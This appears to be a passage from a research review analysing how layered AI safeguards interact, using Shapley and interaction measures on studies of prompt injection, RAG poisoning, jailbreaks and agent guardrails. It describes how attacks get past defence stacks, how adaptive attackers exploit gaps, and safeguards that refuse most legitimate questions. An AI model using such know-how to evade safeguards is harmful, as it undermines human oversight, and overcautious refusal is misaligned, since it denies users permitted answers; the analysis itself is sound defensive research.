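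The general formula for a set's dividend adds v(T) for every subset T, but subtracts it if T has an odd number fewer members than the set. *shapiq* (2024), a software package for calculating interactions, also calls dividends Möbius interactions. It notes that the protection of any stack is the sum of the dividends of all the sets inside it, so converting to dividends loses no information.

*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) derives a safeguard's marginal contribution from its dividends. When safeguard i joins a group, it adds the dividends of all the sets that contain i and otherwise only members of the group. If the group is the rest of the stack, the sum covers every set that contains i. Its removal loss is therefore the sum of all those dividends, and

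removal loss − standalone effect = the sum of the dividends of all sets of two or more that contain i.

Dividends of opposite sign can cancel in this sum. The table gives them for the three invented stacks of interchangeable safeguards from the start.

| | Overlapping pairs | Peak at two | Rising throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend of one safeguard | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Dividend of each pair | −10 | 10 | 5 |
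| Dividend of all three | 25 | −18 | 0 |
| Removal loss | 15 | 12 | 20 |
| Shapley value | 8.3 | 14 | 15 |
| Shapley interaction index of each pair | 2.5 | 1 | 5 |

The safeguards in the stack that peaks at two look nearly independent because three large interactions almost cancel, leaving 10 + 10 − 18 = 2 points.

The index in the last row extends the Shapley value to pairs. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) credits it to Grabisch and Roubens and notes that computing it exactly is NP-hard in general (no known method avoids steeply growing work as components are added). For two safeguards, it averages their interaction over the possible settings of the others, with weights that depend on how many others are present. With three safeguards, the index for A and B is the plain average of their interaction without C and with C, which equals d(AB) + d(ABC)/2. In the stack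 that peaks at two, the interaction is +10 without C and −8 with C, so the index is +1. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) gives the general rule, which divides each larger set's dividend by one more than the number of extra members.

The average's one real advantage is precision. Each safeguard added to a set doubles the number of measurements in its dividend, which increases the standard error. With 200 separate attempts per system and rates near 50%, the standard error is 7 points for a pair, 10 for a triple and 20 for a group of five. But a tester who has run all 32 subsets of five safeguards can average a pair's interaction equally over the eight settings of the other three, reducing the standard error to 2.5 points. *Faith-Shap* (2022) describes the Shapley index and the related Banzhaf index as weighted averages of this kind. Testers can therefore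 estimate the average interaction fairly well with far less data than they need to estimate how it depends on the rest of the stack.

### All 32 subsets of an agent's components

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) applies most of these methods to real data, though it measures an agent's task performance rather than its safety. The agent's prompt could contain any of five components: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Liu tested all 32 subsets with Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, on 100 HotpotQA questions that require combining several facts. Answers were scored from 0 to 100 by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. The agent scored 4.7 with no components, 28.4 with tool use alone and 21.0 with all five.

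| Component | Gain when added alone | Loss when removed from all five | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 23.7 | 18.3 | 17.7 |
| Structured reasoning | 5.2 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| Reflection | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Memory | 2.8 | −4.4 | −1.6 |
| Planning | −3.7 | −0.3 | −2.9 |

Tool use dominates on every measure, partly because its text also tells the agent how to submit an answer. Reflection looks irrelevant on every measure, but its effect varies across the 32 scores. Adding it to tool use alone lowers the score by 7.2 points, while adding it to planning, tool use and reasoning raises it by 10.7. Either reflection has strong interactions that cancel out, or these differences are noise.

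The first of Liu's three findings about interactions concerns submodularity, the property that a component contributes less the more others are present. Of the 325 comparisons that can be made from the 32 scores, 183 (56%) violate it. But about half would also violate it in a perfectly additive system with random noise, and the 95% interval for the share is 43% to 66%. Liu therefore doesn't claim that the share differs from chance, and relies instead on the submodularity ratio, which has a median of 0.52 where a submodular system would have at least 1. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because four of the five components have small effects, and a ratio of two small, noisy gains can be far from 1 even if the true gains are equal. None of the 20 largest violations is significant after correction.

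The second finding is a three-way synergy of 17.5 points between tool use, reasoning and reflection, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 35.2. Liu rightly calls it exploratory, because it is one of 26 interactions and its p-value of 0.027, from a one-sided test, would not be significant after correction even for the ten triples alone. Liu also repeated some of the subsets with ten random seeds. Tool use alone then averaged 23.3 instead of 28.4, and the three components together averaged 22.0 instead of 27.1. Using the ten-seed averages for the four subsets with tool use, and the original scores for the other four, reduces the synergy to 9.3 points. Given the reported spread between questions, detecting an effect of that size would take about 720 questions per subset rather than 100.

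The score for tool use alone also enters the dividend of every larger set that contains tool use. It is subtracted for pairs, added for triples and subtracted for groups of four, so a score that is too high makes pairs look antagonistic and triples synergistic. In Liu's 32 scores, the dividends of sets containing tool use are negative for all four pairs, positive for all six triples and negative for all four groups of four. Adding memory to the supposedly synergistic trio gives a four-way dividend of −17.7, so the three-way synergy disappears when memory is present. It is unclear from Liu's data whether memory cancels the synergy or the synergy was never there.

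From the third finding, by contrast, Liu concludes that the interference is mainly additive and that developers can assess components independently. A model that gives each component a fixed effect, with no interactions, explains 91.6% of the variation in the 32 scores. Adding all ten pair interactions raises this only to 93.7%. When Liu predicted each score from the other 31, the simple model explained 87.2% of the variation and the pairwise model 74.8%, which suggests that the pair terms mostly fit noise.

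Most of that success comes from tool use, whose presence or absence alone explains 86% of the variation. Fixed effects for the other four components explain only about two fifths of the remaining variation. Still, the simple model's typical error is about 2.8 points, while the scores of subsets with tool use varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 2.7 to 4.9, though some of that variation shifts all subsets together. The departures from additivity are thus about as large as the noise. Because the simple model performed better, these data give no good reason to abandon additivity. Its better performance doesn't rule out the three-way synergy, however, since neither model includes three-way terms.

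That undermines the study's recommendation not to rely on adding components one at a time and stopping when none helps. Liu reports that on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this procedure would stop at tool use alone, with 22% correct, and miss the best subset, with 43%. But the study's own results give 33% for tool use with reflection, so the procedure would continue and reach 43% by adding structured reasoning. On HotpotQA, it stops at tool use alone, which had the highest score.

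Adding memory to tool use lowered the score by 10.4 points in the first run but by only 0.6 on average over ten seeds. The number of comparisons also matters. Of the ten larger subsets in the ten-seed comparison, six scored significantly below tool use alone before correction. After Holm's correction across all ten, only two remain significant, and both contain planning. The full set of five scored 5.6 points below tool use alone (p = 0.023), which is not significant after correction. But that comparison was the study's main question, so a reader could reasonably accept it without a correction.

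Half of the 32 subsets (a half fraction) would have been enough for the main result. The average effect of tool use is 16.2 points across all 32 subsets, 15.8 across the 16 with an odd number of components, and 16.5 across the other 16. The effect of planning is less stable, at −5.1 in one half and −1.6 in the other. In either half, the three-way interaction of tool use, reasoning and reflection could not be separated from the pair interaction of planning and memory (the two are aliased). An experimenter with a fixed budget could have run 16 subsets on 200 questions each, learned as much about the single components, and tested the three-way synergy separately on the eight subsets that define it.

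## What have tests of AI safeguard stacks found?

Four more studies report attack success rates with neither safeguard, with each alone and with both. Three of them cover every pair in a stack of three safeguards, and the fourth covers a stack of two. In these tests, safeguards that can each block an attack usually overlap. The clearest synergy is between a module that records risk and one that acts on the record, and the researchers who found it had not predicted it.

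### When refusals count as protection

LightRAG is an open-source program that lets a language model answer questions from a collection of documents. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tests a LightRAG system built on UK building regulations by planting false text in it. An attack succeeded if the system gave the attacker's false value for a requirement, such as the width of an escape stair.

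The stack had three safeguards. The retrieval layer blocked passages from documents that weren't on an approved list. The graph layer deleted links in the system's network of extracted facts that contradicted a table of known values. The generation layer used a second model to check each answer against the evidence it cited, and withheld answers it couldn't confirm. The experiment tested all eight combinations with 72 targeted questions and 78 others, each asked three times. The graph layer had no measurable effect in any combination, partly because its table covered only about half the questions. The table below shows the four combinations without it.

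| Active layers | Attack success rate | Targeted questions refused | Targeted questions answered correctly | Other questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Retrieval | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| Generation | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Both | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |

The retrieval layer raises the share of correct answers to targeted questions by 43.5 points alone and by 14.8 points when the generation layer is active, an interaction of −28.7 points. These figures measure accuracy rather than protection, and a refusal counts as a wrong answer. The sign of the interaction reverses when the gains are expressed as ratios. The retrieval layer doubles the number of correct answers alone and multiplies it by 4.2 when the generation layer is active, because the generation layer alone leaves very few correct answers.

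For protection, the interaction is 2.3 + 4.6 − 15.7 − 0 = −8.8 points. It could not have been any higher. The rate with both safeguards can't fall below zero, so for any pair

I ≤ r_A + r_B − r₀,

and the right-hand side here is already −8.8. The negative sign follows from how well each layer worked alone, whatever happened when they ran together. If the two layers worked independently, attacks would succeed in about 0.7% of runs, or one or two of the 216. None succeeded, which is compatible with independence and with synergy in ratios.

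The layers also lowered the attack success rate in very different ways. Before the first attack, He registered a pass mark of half the undefended system's attack success rate. Six of the seven defended combinations met it, but the four with the generation layer did so while refusing 69% to 80% of targeted questions. In the registered runs, that layer never found a contradiction between an answer and its evidence. It withheld answers because it could not confirm them, including the answers to most ordinary questions. A system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so the generation layer's 11.1 points of protection are weak evidence that it can recognise false text.

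The retrieval layer may reduce this damage. It adds 2.6 points of accuracy on the other questions alone and 16.7 points when combined with the generation layer, an interaction of +14.1 points. With 78 questions, the standard error is about 8 points if we ignore the pairing of questions, so the interaction could be due to chance.

The thesis also describes a published test of RAGuard, a two-layer defence for similar systems that combines a document filter with a specially trained retriever. The filter stopped every attack in the test, both alone and with the retriever. The retriever's removal loss is therefore zero, and the interaction is the negative of the protection the retriever gives alone, so the layers are redundant unless the retriever does harm by itself.

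### A claim of synergy that its own figures rule out

*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) claims that three safeguards for a customer-support chatbot have a greater effect together than the sum of their separate effects. The first layer screens the user's message. The second scans retrieved documents and labels each piece of text by source, to show the model which sources may give it instructions. The third checks the answer before the user sees it. The researchers tested all eight combinations of the layers on 284 attacks and averaged the results across three older models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B).

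The attack success rate was 71.4% with no layers, 44.2% with only the first, 51.8% with only the second and 38.6% with only the third. The table compares the rate for each larger combination with the two standard predictions.

| Layers | Measured rate | If effects added | If layers were independent | Joint protection minus sum of standalone effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 31.5% | 24.6% | 32.1% | −6.9 points |
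| 1 and 3 | 26.7% | 11.4% | 23.9% | −15.3 points |
| 2 and 3 | 22.4% | 19.0% | 28.0% | −3.4 points |
| All three | 11.3% | −8.2% | 17.3% | −19.5 points |

The full stack gives 60.1 points of protection, less than the 79.6-point sum of the three layers' standalone effects. Ahmed and colleagues' claim that the stack exceeds this sum could not have been true for any result, because there were only 71.4 points of attack success to prevent. They support the claim by pointing out that the full stack does better than every pair of layers. That comparison shows that removing any one layer reduces protection (by 11.1, 15.4 or 20.2 points, depending on the layer), but each loss is smaller than the same layer's standalone effect.

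Unlike the LightRAG result, the negative pairwise interactions were not inevitable, because all three additive predictions for pairs were well above zero and each pair had room to do better than predicted. Only the interaction between the first and third layers is clearly negative, with a standard error of about 5.6 points if the 284 attacks are independent. These are the two layers the designers had linked, so that the first passed warnings about suspicious messages to the third.

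The true uncertainty is probably larger, because many of the attacks are rewordings of others. The reported size of the dataset is also inconsistent. Its three sources add up to 2,240 attacks before the split into training and test sets, including 1,440 rewordings, but the dataset table gives a total of 2,840.

The false alarm rates also seem inconsistent. The first layer alone wrongly blocks 5.1% of harmless queries, but the full stack blocks only 4.8%. The first layer sees every message before the others act, so the full stack should block at least as many. The researchers say the second layer removes injected text before it reaches the third, but this would not explain the lower rate, because harmless queries contain no attack to remove. A setting may have changed between tests, which would also affect the comparison of attack success rates.

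Measured by ratios, the full stack looks synergistic, with a rate of 11.3%, lower than the 17.3% that independence predicts. But the layers may not be helping each other, because safeguards that specialise in different attacks produce the same result.

### Specialised safeguards can look synergistic

Suppose half of all attacks arrive in messages and half in documents. One safeguard stops every attack in messages, and the other stops every attack in documents. The attack success rate is 100% with neither, 50% with either one and 0% with both. The effects are additive, and neither safeguard makes the other work better. But if the safeguards worked independently, the rate with both would be 25%, so the pair looks synergistic when effects are measured as ratios. The 25% figure assumes that each safeguard is as likely to stop the attacks its partner misses as any others, but here each one stops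 all the attacks its partner misses.

The chatbot's first layer has no access to documents, which contain 100 of the 284 test attacks. Specialisation could therefore explain some or all of the apparent synergy.

*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that allows a direct check of this. It tested three guardrails for applications made up of one or more agents. A local guard looks for planted instructions and unintended tool calls within each agent. Deterministic checks use ordinary code to enforce permitted routes, message formats and capabilities. Semantic checks use a language model to judge whether a message fits the role the developer gave an agent. The researchers ran all eight on/off combinations with GPT-5.6-Terra on 6,615 attack episodes from six benchmarks. The table gives the results for the local guard and the semantic checks, with the deterministic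 checks off. One benchmark, OmniLeak, has no separate row because almost no attacks on it succeeded.

| Benchmark | Neither | Local guard | Semantic checks | Both | Interaction | Joint rate if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACIArena | 24.0% | 23.8% | 12.0% | 12.0% | −0.2 points | 11.9% |
| AgentLeak | 23.1% | 10.2% | 5.7% | 4.4% | −11.6 points | 2.5% |
| ASB | 44.6% | 15.0% | 36.6% | 14.2% | −7.2 points | 12.3% |
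| OverThink | 34.5% | 0.0% | 34.6% | 0.0% | +0.1 points | 0.0% |
| TAMAS | 7.6% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 2.3% | −2.0 points | 1.6% |
| All six | 27.1% | 7.8% | 21.7% | 5.1% | −2.7 points | 6.2% |

The pair's apparent synergy comes from pooling benchmarks on which different guards work. Only the local guard helps on OverThink, and only the semantic checks clearly help on ACIArena. In the pooled results, the pair's rate is 5.1%, better than the 6.2% that independence predicts. But calculating the independent prediction for each benchmark and then averaging by number of episodes gives 4.5%, which is below the measured rate. The pair doesn't clearly beat the independent prediction on any single benchmark, and it does worse than predicted on AgentLeak, ASB and TAMAS.

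Measuring the interaction in percentage points avoids this problem, because the pooled interaction is then the weighted average of the interactions on the separate benchmarks. It is −2.7 points with the deterministic checks off (standard error about 0.9 points if the episodes are independent) and −1.5 points with them on.

Most of the overlap comes from AgentLeak and ASB. On AgentLeak, which tests for leaks of private information, the local guard lowers the attack success rate by 12.9 percentage points on its own, but by only 1.3 more once the semantic checks are in place. With both guards there were about 29 leaks, compared with about 17 expected if the guards failed independently. The gap is roughly two standard errors, which is borderline evidence that the two guards tend to miss the same attacks.

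The deterministic checks lower the overall rate by 0.7 points alone and by 0.3 when added to the other two, which is within the margin of error. These checks may do little, or the benchmarks may contain few attacks that break the declared routes and formats.

The pooled ranking also depends on the mix of benchmarks. OverThink supplies more than a third of the episodes, and its attacks succeed if they make the agent do far more reasoning. About 12 of the local guard's 19.3 points of overall protection come from OverThink. An operator who worries mainly about data leaks would rank the semantic checks first.

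Kachuee and colleagues claim complementary coverage, not superadditivity, and their figures support that. Removing the local guard from the full stack loses 17.2 points, compared with its standalone effect of 19.3. Removing the semantic checks loses 2.9 points, compared with their standalone effect of 5.4. Both losses are smaller than the standalone effects, but neither guard makes the other unnecessary.

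### Near-total removal losses with opposite meanings

Removing one safeguard sometimes restores almost all of the attack success that the stack had prevented. This can happen whether the safeguard works by itself or only with another safeguard.

*APEX* (2026) describes a defence with two checks on an agent's actions, WRAP and PLANT. The defence builds a contract from the user's request that lists the permitted actions and where their details may come from. WRAP blocks any action that the contract doesn't justify. PLANT puts traceable markers in outside content and blocks any action that contains a marker. A recovery step then helps the agent continue the task. Only WRAP and PLANT can block an action, so removing one also tests the other on its own, with the recovery step left on. The experiments used DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

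| Checks active | ASB-OPI | MCPTox | SkillInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 59.80% | 36.20% | 28.89% |
| WRAP only | 0.00% | 6.45% | 3.33% |
| PLANT only | 57.60% | 4.15% | 2.22% |
| Both | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.56% |
| Interaction | −2.20 points | −25.60 points | −23.90 points |

On ASB-OPI, a benchmark of instructions planted in tool results, removing WRAP from the full defence raises attack success from 0% to 57.6%, while removing PLANT changes nothing. WRAP alone lowers attack success from 59.8% to 0%, so the large loss from removing it is not due to synergy. PLANT alone lowers attack success by only 2.2 points, so removing it changes nothing both because it has little effect on this benchmark and because it overlaps with WRAP.

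Both checks work well alone on the other two benchmarks. On MCPTox, WRAP alone prevents 29.75 percentage points and PLANT alone 32.05, but removing either from the pair loses only a few points because the other remains. *APEX* calls this complementary protection, which is correct in that each check stops some attacks the other misses, but measured in percentage points the two are also strongly redundant.

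When the effects are compared as ratios, the attack success rates are again too close to zero to show clearly whether the safeguards interact. If the safeguards acted independently, the success rate against them together would be 0.7% on MCPTox, where no attack succeeded, and 0.3% on SkillInject, where the measured 0.56% is consistent with one success in 180 attacks. The text accompanying the results also gives 6.45% instead of 3.33% for WRAP alone on SkillInject. Using 6.45% would change the SkillInject interaction to −20.8 points but not its sign.

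The recovery step blocks nothing itself, yet removing it raises attack success on SkillInject to 3.89%, slightly more than removing either check does. The difference between 3.89% and 3.33% is consistent with one attack out of 180, so the order of the three is probably chance. There are no results for removing the recovery step together with each single check, so we can't tell whether it interacts with the checks.

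*Safety Does Not Compose* reports larger removal losses but has no standalone tests to compare them with. The study tests LoopHarness, a defence for agents that work unattended through many rounds. LoopHarness has five modules, and the researchers designed one family of attacks for each, running 200 attack episodes per family. Across all families, attacks succeeded in 0.1% of episodes with all five modules in place and 97.6% with only the agent's ordinary safeguards.

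| Module removed | Success of the attacks aimed at it | Removal loss for those attacks | Overall attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake monitor | 97.5% | 97.5 points | 19.6% |
| Memory guard | 96.0% | 96.0 points | 19.3% |
| Stopping arbiter | 97.5% | 97.5 points | 19.6% |
| Risk record | 97.0% | 97.0 points | 19.5% |
| Governor | 97.0% | 96.5 points | 38.8% |

These losses show that the other four modules can't replace the missing one against its family of attacks, but they don't show whether it could stop those attacks alone. If the intake monitor could stop its family of attacks without help, its standalone effect would also be 97.5 points, and there would be no synergy. If it needed the other modules, its standalone effect could be zero and the removal loss would be the same. Distinguishing these cases requires testing the intake monitor alone, but the researchers tested no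 full-strength module by itself. They tested only a weaker version of the risk record and a simplified arbiter without the other modules.

We can still bound the effect of removing two modules. Removing only the memory guard let through none of the attacks aimed at the intake monitor. If losing a second module doesn't make the system safer, between 97.5% and 100% of these attacks should get through with both removed. The interaction between the two modules, with the other three in place, is then between −2.5 and 0 percentage points. The intake monitor therefore doesn't depend specifically on the memory guard, though it could still depend on at least one of several interchangeable modules.

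The risk record and the governor show the opposite result. For the attacks aimed at the risk record, the success rate was 0% with both modules and 97% with either one removed. The researchers never removed both, but that rate can't exceed 100%, so the interaction with the other three modules present is at least

97 + 97 − 100 − 0 = 94 points.

The synergy also appears when effects are measured as ratios. Even if the rate with both safeguards removed were 100%, two independent safeguards would lower it only to 94.1%, whereas the observed rate with both in place was 0%.

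The governor uses the risk record's evidence of earlier violations to block later actions, just as the ownership rule uses ownership labels. The researchers had predicted that removing the governor would not open this family of attacks, but they report that it did.

The dependency also appears in the overall figures. The five overall removal losses add up to 116.3 points, more than the 97.5 points of protection the stack provides, mainly because the attacks on the risk record count twice, once when that module is missing and again when the governor is missing.

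Weakening the risk record gave a different result from removing it. In three test settings, attacks succeeded 0%, 97.0% and 97.5% of the time against a version whose stored risk fades over time, but never against the full version. The synergy therefore depends on how the record works as well as on whether it is present. A drawback of the full version is that a serious violation keeps the risk score raised for the rest of the session. In a test of attacks meant only to trigger this state, no episode completed all its legitimate work.

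The near-total losses also depend on the choice of attacks. The researchers wrote each family of attacks to break a rule that a particular module enforces, and counted an attack as successful if it broke that rule, so the module will look essential against those attacks. The study doesn't show how common such attacks would be in use. It also used one assignment of models to roles and one random seed, so it doesn't show whether the same losses would occur with another model.

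### How the evidence compares

The table lists these five studies alongside five discussed earlier. Its last numerical column gives r_A + r_B − r₀, the upper limit on the interaction.

| Study | Design | Measured interaction, in points | Highest possible, in points | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He | All 8 subsets, 216 targeted runs each | −8.8 for retrieval and generation | −8.8 | Moderate: preregistered, but one system and many refusals |
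| Ahmed and colleagues | All 8 subsets, 284 attacks, three models | −6.9, −15.3 and −3.4 | +24.6, +11.4 and +19.0 | Moderate for the first and third layers, weak for the other pairs |
| Kachuee and colleagues | All 8 subsets, 6,615 attack episodes | −2.7 for local and semantic guards | +2.4 | Strong for one model and these benchmarks |
| *APEX* | All four cells on three benchmarks | −2.2, −25.6 and −23.9 | −2.2, −25.6 and −23.3 | Strong for MCPTox and SkillInject, weak for ASB-OPI |
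| *Safety Does Not Compose* | Single removals, 200 episodes per attack family | At least +94 for risk record and governor; others unknown | At most +97 if removing both is no safer than removing one | Strong for this pair and its attacks; no standalone tests |
| So and colleagues | All 16 subsets of four written rules | −68.4 for owner label and credential match | −68.4 | Strong in one simulated environment |
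| Zhou and colleagues | All four cells, 400 harmful prompts | −9.75 for input and output checks | −9.5 | Strong for direct harmful requests |
| *AgentSys* | All four cells, with isolation always on | −1.25 for sanitizer and validator | −0.5 | Weak: very few successful attacks |
| Karunanithi | Better or worse manifests with a rule; cells without the rule assumed | +72.7 for better manifests and the rule | +72.7 | Moderate: depends on the assumed cells |
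| Voroshilov | Selected subsets, 15 runs each | Unknown | Unknown | Moderate for one redundant pair of controls; standalone tests missing |

Redundancy is better documented than synergy. It appears in agents, chatbots and document search, and in written rules as well as automatic filters. Only one pair of safeguards has strong support for synergy in protection. Both positive results in the table arise because one component supplies information that another needs. The measured negative results mostly involve safeguards that can each stop an attack alone. How two safeguards work is therefore a better guide to the likely sign of their interaction than how many safeguards there are or how varied their names are.

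The evidence for explicit claims of synergy is weak. *AgentSys* found synergy only in usefulness, Singh and colleagues found it only in how much attacks slowed down, and Ahmed and colleagues' own figures contradict their claim.

Several of the negative results follow from the floor at zero. In these cases the operator still has redundancy, because losing one safeguard leaves most of the protection in place, but the results are weak evidence that the safeguards fail on the same attacks. The results on ASB in the MAS-Guard study and for the chatbot's first and third layers are more informative about overlap, because both interactions were negative when positive ones were possible.

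Selective reporting could distort these findings. Developers who publish a new defence have a reason to show that every part is necessary. They may make removal losses look larger by dropping parts with no removal loss before publication, choosing attacks that suit each remaining part, or keeping the version of the full stack that scored best by chance. If they also leave out standalone tests, readers can't see whether the parts overlap and can easily mistake large removal losses for synergy.

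On the other hand, developers tune defences until almost no test attack succeeds, which pushes interactions below zero when they are measured in percentage points. Researchers interested in redundancy may choose stacks where they expect to find it, as So and colleagues did when they studied rules that could stand in for each other. These ten studies are not a random sample of deployed systems, so the share with negative interactions doesn't estimate how often safeguards overlap in practice.

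Full tables of results make selective reporting easier to detect. *Safety Does Not Compose* discusses its failed prediction only in an appendix, but its main table includes the results of every module removal against every family of attacks, so readers can find the dependency without the appendix. Ahmed and colleagues published all eight rates, so anyone can check their claim of synergy with a few subtractions.

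## Does a measured synergy hold for another model or another attacker?

Most of the interactions in the previous section come from one language model and one set of attacks. A safeguard prevents harm only when it stops an attack that the model would have carried out. The attacker determines which attacks arrive, and the task determines what can go wrong. All four attack success rates in a two-safeguard test therefore depend on the model, the attacker and the task, and so does the interaction calculated from them. For example, the pruned harness that So and colleagues tested was safe with one model but not with a weaker one.

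### Three kinds of shared failure

People who stack safeguards hope that one will catch what another misses. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the seven-safeguard comparison mentioned earlier, examines this hope with 100 harmful requests and two older open-weight models. The researchers ran every automated attack three times from a fresh start. Most of the results below are for Vicuna-7B, which has weak safety training. The other model, Llama-2-7B, refuses far more often. The study separates three quantities:

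- shared requests: whether an attacker who can write a different prompt for each safeguard gets the same harmful requests past both;
- joint failure: whether the same prompt gets past both safeguards;
- stack success: how often an attacker succeeds against the assembled stack.

Two safeguards can have many shared requests but no joint failures if each catches the prompts written for the other. Joint failure doesn't determine stack success either, because an attacker can look for prompts that get past every safeguard at once, and one safeguard may change the input the next receives.

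In one example from the study, one safeguard filters out text that the model finds improbable, and the other is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. When the researchers attacked the two separately, the correlation between which requests succeeded against each was 0.58, but on 800 shared prompts it was 1, because neither safeguard blocked any of them.

For joint failure, let r_A and r_B be the attack success rates with A alone and B alone, and let ρ be the correlation between the two outcomes on the same inputs. The share of inputs that get past both is

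r_A r_B + ρ√[r_A(1 − r_A) r_B(1 − r_B)].

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. Both filters miss 1% of attacks if ρ is 0, 5.5% if ρ is 0.5, and 10% if ρ is 1. Removing one filter then raises the share of attacks that get through by 9, 4.5 or 0 percentage points, respectively.

A positive correlation doesn't prove that two safeguards share a weakness, because some attacks fail regardless of the safeguards. In the earlier example with rates of 60%, 50% and 45%, independent safeguards would let 37.5% of attacks past both, and the formula then gives ρ = 0.60.

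The researchers therefore measured a control correlation by running the same attack repeatedly against the model with no safeguards and comparing which requests succeeded. The correlation between two runs averaged 0.620. The fifteen pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model had correlations between 0.488 and 0.646, so no pair clearly exceeded the control. Adjusting for how easily each request succeeded against the unprotected model removed 71% of the average correlation. The researchers conclude that the safeguards are not independent, but that the experiment can't attribute their shared failures to particular pairs of mechanisms.

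This result was almost inevitable for most pairs, because five of the six safeguards had no clear effect on attack success. Comparing two of those is nearly the same as comparing two unprotected runs. The guard model did work, but it blocked so many attacks that there were too few failures to measure any correlation well. The study therefore leaves open whether effective safeguards tend to share weaknesses.

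### Predicted and measured stacks

A team that has tested each safeguard alone might predict a stack's attack success rate by counting the requests that got past every one of them. This method gives 47.3% for the six safeguards without the guard model, but the rate was 57.3% when the researchers attacked the assembled stack. The best single safeguard had a rate of 64.7%, so adding the other five lowered it by 7.4 points instead of the predicted 17.4. All four pairs that the researchers assembled also did worse than predicted, by 6.7 to 8.7 points.

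The researchers attribute these gaps to interactions between the safeguards, but luck in the attacks can produce them too. Each run against the unprotected model succeeds on about 74% of requests. With a correlation of 0.620, two runs both succeed on

0.74² + 0.620 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 66.7%

of requests, which is 7.3 points lower than either run. The stack of two probes also had a gap of 7.3 points, although neither probe blocked any of the final prompts written against it. A prediction built from separate attacks can therefore be too low even if the safeguards do nothing.

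Refusals of harmless requests are better evidence of a real interaction, because they don't depend on how well an attack went. When tested one at a time, the seven safeguards refused 60 of 100 harmless requests between them. All seven together refused 83, including 23 that none had refused alone. Two of the safeguards change what the model generates. One is a system prompt that encourages refusal, and the other, the perturbation aggregator, runs several altered copies of each request and follows the majority. The researchers suggest these two together cause refusals that neither causes alone.

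### A different attacker reverses the ranking

The researchers then repeated the test with a language model as the attacker, which revised its own prompts. It tried about a thirtieth as many prompts as the automated search had.

| Safeguard | Success of the automated search | Success of the language-model attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 65% | 19% |
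| System prompt encouraging refusal | 75% | 7% |

Attack success against the guard model rose from 3% to 19%, even though the new attacker was much weaker against the unprotected model. The researchers note that 81% of attempts failed against the guard, but 78% failed with no safeguard. The guard's protection therefore fell from 71 percentage points to 3, and 3 points is too small to distinguish from zero with 300 attempts per condition. The system prompt's protection rose from zero to 15 points.

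A team choosing a single safeguard would pick the guard model based on the first column and the system prompt based on the second. The system prompt also refuses more harmless requests, 39% compared with 26% for the guard. A removal loss also depends on the attacker, because it compares two attack success rates that do.

Changing the model had a similar effect. On identical prompts, the perturbation aggregator lowered attack success from 76% to 54% with Vicuna, but with Llama-2 attack success was 15% without it and 17% with it. Another probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts with Llama-2 and only 30 with Vicuna, but it made little difference to attack success with Llama-2 because most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway.

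### Fixed and adaptive attackers

Many benchmarks replay the same attacks against every version of a stack. This limits the interactions they can find. Suppose that each attack always has the same outcome, that no safeguard helps an attack, and that an attack gets past two safeguards together exactly when it gets past each one alone. Then

I = −(share of attacks that succeed with no safeguards but fail against A alone and against B alone).

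If an attacker doesn't retry or change method, safeguards that can each block the attack can't have a positive interaction, measured in percentage points. This helps explain why such safeguards mostly overlapped in the previous section's tests. They can still be synergistic against an attacker who does retry or change method.

The table shows invented success rates for three attack methods.

| Attack method | No safeguards | A only | B only | A and B | Interaction |
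|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 10% | 10% | 5% | −45 points |
| Y | 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Z | 50% | 10% | 50% | 10% | 0 |
| Best method for each system | 60% | 50% | 50% | 10% | +30 points |

A researcher who collected attacks against the unprotected system would probably choose method X and find that the safeguards overlap strongly. Removing A from the pair would seem to lose only 5 points. An attacker who adapts uses Y when only A is present and Z when only B is present. The safeguards are synergistic against this attacker, and removing A loses 40 points.

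The sign can change again if someone discovers a method that succeeds 45% of the time against all four systems. The best rates then become 60%, 50%, 50% and 45%, and the interaction falls to −5 points, even though the safeguards haven't changed and the new method shows no interaction when tested by itself.

A fixed attack set also depends on which system the attacks were collected against. If it contains only attacks that beat the full stack, attack success starts at 100% and removing a safeguard can't raise it, so every safeguard looks useless. A set collected against safeguard A alone makes A look useless too, because it leaves out every attack that A stops.

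Adaptive tests have a different weakness because the search for prompts may go better against one system than another. With Llama-2, the automated search succeeded on 15% of requests against the unprotected model and 50% against the perturbation aggregator, so the safeguard appeared to add 35 percentage points of harm. But in the run where the researchers tried the prompts found against the aggregator on the unprotected model, they succeeded 42% of the time there too. Most of the apparent harm therefore came from better prompts. The searches against safeguards also had an advantage because they started with the prompts found against the unprotected model. Testers can reduce this problem by giving every search the same effort, pooling the prompts from all of them and trying the whole pool on each system.

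### The same guardrails on two models

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tests safeguards in a simulated nuclear control room, where a team of AI agents runs the plant and an attacker sends them messages over up to ten turns. An attack succeeds if the plant loses one of six critical safety functions, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of the agents' text. It switches two protections on and off: a stack of ten guardrail layers, which includes sender checks and a two-person rule, and an advisor agent that reviews decisions. The same language model runs every agent, including the advisor.

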